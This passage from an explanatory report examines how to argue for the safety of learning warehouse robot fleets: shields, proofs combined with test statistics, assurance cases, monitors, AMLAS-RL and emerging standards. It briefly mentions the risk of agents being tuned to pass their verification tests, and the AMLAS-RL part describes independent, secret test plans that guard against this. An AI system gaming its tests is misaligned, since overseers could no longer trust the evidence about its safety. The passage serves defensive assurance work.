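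They also present a learning algorithm with a proven limit on its total shortfall over K episodes. Apart from constants and logarithms, the limit is

H² S √(AK) + D

where H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states, A the number of joint actions, and D the extra harm that the compromised agents could have done but did not. If they always do their worst, D is zero and the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. With the warehouse's 4 × 10¹¹ joint states and 500 steps, however, the limit would say nothing useful until the fleet had completed more than 10²⁸ shifts.

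If the compromised agents do reveal themselves, the team can try to isolate them. *BARD-MARL* (2026) does this for traffic signals that share information. It gives each signal a suspicion score, flags those with the highest scores and cuts their communication links. In the experiments, the number of signals flagged is based on an assumed share of compromised signals, but an operator would not normally know that share. Cutting the links keeps false information from spreading, but a flagged signal still controls its own intersection.

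A hacked robot can still drive after its radio is cut off. A shield may restrict the other robots to moves that are safe whatever their teammates do, but this may not prevent a collision, because the hacked robot can drive into one that is standing still. To prevent this, every robot needs a device that its software cannot override, such as a proximity sensor that cuts power to the motor. In the fault tree, the hacked robot and the failed sensor are the two inputs of an AND gate, and their probabilities multiply only if the attacker cannot disable the sensor too.

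## How do proofs and failure statistics combine into one safety argument?

A proof that a shield prevents collisions holds only under its assumptions, but an engineer can measure how often the real warehouse breaks them. Let A be the event that every assumption holds throughout a mission. A failure happens either while A holds or while it does not, so

P(failure) = P(failure and A) + P(failure and not A) ≤ P(failure | A) + P(not A)

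The chance of failure is at most the chance of failure while the assumptions hold plus the chance that the assumptions are false. This bound holds even if these events are not independent.

Suppose an engineer has proved that the fleet's shield prevents every collision as long as each robot knows its position to within half a metre. The first term is then zero. If some robot's position error exceeds half a metre in one mission out of 10,000, the second term is 0.0001. The strictest claim the proof alone supports is therefore at most one collision in 10,000 missions.

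The true collision rate is probably lower, because a robot with a large position error may be alone in its aisle. If only one in ten missions with a large error ends in a collision, the overall rate is at most one in 100,000. But the engineer has to measure that fraction, because the proof does not cover these missions.

The sensor error rate needs evidence too. Showing that fewer than one mission in 10,000 has a large position error takes about 30,000 missions without one, as many as a direct test for collisions. The proof still saves effort because a collision test has to use the actual team, while the engineer can record position errors as a robot drives alone or follows an older policy, provided it covers the same parts of the floor.

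### Doubts about the proof itself

Position errors vary from mission to mission, but other possible flaws would be present in every mission. The specification may omit a kind of collision, such as one with a shelf that sticks out into the next cell. The model may leave out slipping wheels, or the shield's software may differ from the design the engineer verified. If experts put the chances of these flaws at 3%, 5% and 2%, the chance of at least one is at most 10%, whether or not the flaws are related.

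Adding this 10% to the sensor rate bounds the chance of a collision on the next mission at 10.01%. The bound is correct but useless, because it allows for a flawed shield that leads to a collision on every mission. A modest number of test missions would rule that out.

Conservative Bayesian inference can combine the proof with the tests. The experts are 90% confident that the fleet collides at most once in 10,000 missions. The sensors alone use up that whole allowance, so the operator has to claim something looser, such as one in 5,000. The table shows how many missions without a collision the fleet needs for 95% confidence in this claim:

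| Total doubt about the proof | Missions needed |
|---|---|
| 6% | about 1,900 |
| 10% | about 7,500 |
| 20% | about 15,600 |

The classical calculation, which ignores the proof, requires about 15,000. The proof halves the required testing if the experts' doubt is 10% but does not reduce it if their doubt is 20%.

### An assurance case for the fleet

Such an argument can take the form of an assurance case. As Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain, each claim in the hierarchy rests either on narrower claims or directly on evidence. The top claim has to name the system and its use. For the fleet, it could be that fewer than one mission in 5,000 ends in a collision in this warehouse, with these four robots and this joint policy. Six narrower claims support it:

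| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The specification covers every collision that matters | Hazard analysis, replays of past accidents | A worker steps into an aisle |
| 2. The model includes every movement the robots can make | Recorded movements, each compared with the model | A wheel slips on a wet floor |
| 3. The shield prevents every collision in the model | Machine-checked proof | An error in the proof checker |
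| 4. The software runs the shield correctly and on time | Code verification, timing tests | An overloaded processor |
| 5. Position errors exceed half a metre in at most one mission in 10,000 | Comparison with surveyed positions | Dust on a sensor |
| 6. The whole fleet completes its missions without a collision | 7,500 missions drawn from the operational profile | A busier season |

The first five claims justify the experts' prior confidence of 90%, and the sixth raises it to 95%.

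Claims 3 and 4 are matters of verification, which Bloomfield and Rushby note can in principle be perfectly accurate. Claims 1 and 2 are matters of validation, and no calculation can settle them. Bloomfield and Rushby say that identifying the environment's properties is often the most difficult and fault-prone part of systems engineering. Analysts using HAZOP, a method of hazard analysis, consider what would happen if each output were late, wrong or absent. For the fleet, they would consider what robot 1 does if robot 2's position arrives one step late.

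Pieces of evidence may also share a flaw. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) cites earlier work on why diverse evidence need not give independent support. For example, if the engineer builds both the shield's model and the test simulator from a floor plan that omits a pillar, the proof and the simulated tests will agree but both be wrong.

### Monitoring the assumptions

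The fleet can check some assumptions while it operates. A monitor could compare each robot's estimated position with the position given by floor markers and stop the robots when the difference reaches 0.3 metres. A large error then leads to a collision only if the monitor misses it or reacts too late. If the monitor fails in this way for one large error in 20, the bound falls from one collision in 10,000 missions to one in 200,000.

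It is hard to show that the monitor is this good. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one large error in 20, the engineer must see it catch 59 in a row. At one large error per 10,000 missions, 59 would take about 590,000 missions to occur naturally. The engineer can create errors deliberately, for example by covering a sensor, but real errors may be harder to detect. The monitor and the position sensor may also fail together if both rely on the same floor markers and the markers get dirty.

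In a team, stopping only the affected robot is not enough, because the others no longer have its exact position. The monitor has to stop the whole fleet or keep the other robots out of every cell the lost robot could occupy. Either response delays deliveries, so frequent false alarms make the fleet less available.

Monitors can also warn of problems before an assumption fails. Bloomfield and Rushby describe safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether the lesser claims in an assurance case still hold. One of their examples is how often a self-driving car comes within a metre of a pedestrian. The warehouse operator could count position errors above 0.3 metres. An increase for one robot probably means its sensor needs cleaning, while an increase for all four may mean claim 5 is wrong. UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, has extensive requirements for such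 indicators.

### What a policy update does to the case

If the operator retrains robot 2 after approval, claims 3 and 4 still hold, because the shield restricts any policy in the same way. A proof about the old network would no longer apply. Claims 2 and 5 need another check, because the new policy may take robot 2 to parts of the floor where its wheels slip or its sensors work badly. Claim 6 needs new test missions unless the engineer can justify using evidence from the old ones.

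Vehicle regulation has a similar principle. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises a document on AI in cars under which regulated safety systems do not learn in the field. Retraining creates a new version, which must be validated, verified and assessed again, then released through a controlled software update. For a fleet, each version would have to be a version of the vehicles' joint policy.

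Frequent updates also interfere with a method that Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping. An aircraft type needs evidence covering about a billion flight hours over its lifetime, but far fewer for its first year. If engineers are already 95% confident that the system has no faults, Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that n hours without a failure make another 10n hours without one likely. Testing for 10,000 hours can therefore support a first year of 100,000 hours, and that year's record supports the next. The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects that bootstrapping exposes early users to more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this but argue that the risk is tolerable from the start if the prior confidence is justified. The method assumes that the future resembles the past, so an operator who retrains the fleet every month could not simply use the old system's record as evidence for the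 new one.

Moving to a second warehouse raises the same problem. The method in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* does not allow evidence from one deployment to count towards another.

### Guard the policy or examine it?

Bloomfield and Rushby argue for placing as little trust as possible in learned components, an approach they call the dependability perspective. Critical systems such as aircraft need failure rates of about one failure per billion hours, and testing alone would take around 115,000 years to show this. Engineers normally supplement testing with a thorough understanding of the design, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for learned networks. They therefore want simpler, conventionally engineered guards to check what the learned component does. For example, an ordinary navigation system can detect that a drone is leaving its permitted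 airspace, and an ordinary guidance system can bring it back.

A guard can be simple enough for engineers to be fairly sure that it has no faults at all. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, such a "possibly perfect" guard supports very strong claims about the whole system. Suppose the slow policy collides in 0.5% of missions without a shield, and the experts see a 10% chance that the shield is flawed. Even if a flawed shield prevents no collisions, the chance of a collision on the next mission is at most

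0.005 × 0.10 + 0.0001 = 0.0006

or about one in 1,700, where the last term covers large position errors. This calculation does not assume that the policy and the shield fail independently on each mission, because a flaw in the shield is either there on every mission or on none. It does assume that the experts' doubts about the shield are unrelated to the policy's collision rate, and that a flawed shield causes no new collisions, for example by stopping a robot in another's path.

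The bound rises to about one in 240 with the fast policy, which collides in 4% of missions. So evidence about the learned policy matters even to an engineer who relies mainly on the shield.

The strongest objection to guards is that many of them depend on learned perception. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its sensors detected the victim 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying the victim as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, so it never determined the victim's path. A guard that relied on the same perception would have received the same faulty information. A guard without learned perception may only be able to brake hard, which can be disruptive and does not prevent every kind of accident. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that many systems need both guards and evidence about the learned component.

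*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) describes a method for collecting evidence about learned components in six stages: scoping, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage contributes part of a safety case. The method was written for supervised learning, where engineers can inspect a fixed set of training examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to agents that generate their own data by acting. This version, AMLAS-RL, replaces the data sets with plans for training, internal testing and verification. An independent team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers, so the developers cannot tune the agent to pass.

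They tried it on one simulated delivery vehicle. The independent team ran 500 random trials and another 250 that started close to an obstacle. It also used 5,000 trials to estimate a Markov chain, which it analysed with PRISM:

| | Requirement | Developers' tests | Random trials | Trials near the obstacle | Markov chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
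| Average time steps in unsafe zones | at most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Hits the obstacle | at most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues recommend revising the plans before going further. Among the other results, the developers' figure of 60.2% comes from 1,000 trials and has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so it does not establish a rate of at least 60%. The second requirement limits every mission to 20 steps in unsafe zones, but with an average of 15.9, many missions could still exceed that limit. The Markov chain comes from the same simulator as the trials, so analysing it cannot reveal the simulator's errors.

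For collisions between warehouse robots, a verified shield is a better basis for a safety claim than failure statistics, because the robots can report their positions without learned perception and the proof still holds after the policies are retrained. Workers in the aisles would weaken this argument, because the robots would have to detect them. The proof also does not cover whether the fleet delivers its orders, so the operator needs separate evidence about the learned policies.

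### What standards and regulators ask for

The UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted rules for fully driverless cars on 24 June 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the rules as built around a safety case. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers need an audited safety management system, must show that their tests and simulators are credible, and must monitor and report how their cars perform in service. The cars must drive at least as well as a competent human. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft set no single performance threshold, which leaves manufacturers to justify how their evidence fits together.

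In aviation, the main standard for machine learning, ED-324, is still a draft. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), which are writing it, aimed to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now gives a target of 31 December 2026 for the standard and 30 June 2027 for a report on what it lacks for reinforcement learning. The first rule proposal from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. A newer concept paper from EASA (2026), which was open for comments until 12 August 2026, does address reinforcement learning, along with systems that operate without a human present. An anonymous blog post, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), reports that the paper proposes an independent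 oversight system for such cases, which resembles the guards that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend.

For robots, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, found that the existing ISO standards covered individual machines but not the behaviour of a swarm. They adapted AMLAS to swarms, with a public cloakroom run by robots as their example. Their requirements apply to the whole group:

- The swarm has less than one collision above 0.5 metres per second in a day without faults.
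- Fewer than 10% of the robots stand still outside the delivery site at any time.
- Serious collisions increase by less than 0.1% when a tenth of the robots lose all communication.

The parked fleet satisfies every collision formula but would fail the second requirement. However, *AERoS* focuses on behaviour that emerges from interaction, not on learning, while AMLAS-RL covers learning by a single vehicle. As their publishers describe them, none of the rules and drafts above sets requirements for agents that learn together. An operator would have to combine the two methods, for example by adding verification trials in which robots meet head-on in an aisle.

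### What cheaper proofs change

In 2026, AI systems can write long proofs that a computer checks step by step. An engineer does not have to trust the AI, because the checker rejects any step that does not follow. Claims 3 and 4 therefore take less work to establish. An operator who changes the warehouse layout could have the shield proved again instead of relying on an outdated proof, and could verify software that would previously have only been tested. AI can also suggest inductive invariants for the learned policies, and the checker determines whether they hold. The worst-case hardness results still apply, and no AI can prove that an unsafe policy is safe.

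In the earlier example, a proof that removed the 2% doubt about the software would lower the total doubt from 10% to 8% and the number of required test missions from about 7,500 to 5,000. The remaining doubt concerns the specification and the model. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise argue that the conclusions of automated reasoning in general depend on premises that may come from an informal model nobody has validated.

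The AMLAS-RL example appears to contain a specification error of this kind. As printed, one formula requires the vehicle to collide with the obstacle in at least 60% of missions, and another requires it to reach the goal in at most 10%. Imrie and colleagues probably swapped two labels, since their reported results fit the intended requirements. But a proof checker would accept a correct proof of the printed formulas, even though a vehicle that met them would be dangerous.

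Proofs that take little effort to produce can help engineers find mistakes in the specification. Engineers could ask an AI to prove that the specification rules out every recorded accident and still permits a delivery, and a failed attempt would be a reason to examine the specification more closely. These checks cover only the situations somebody thought to include. If the same AI writes both the specification and the software, one misunderstanding can affect both, and the proof that the software meets the specification will still be correct.
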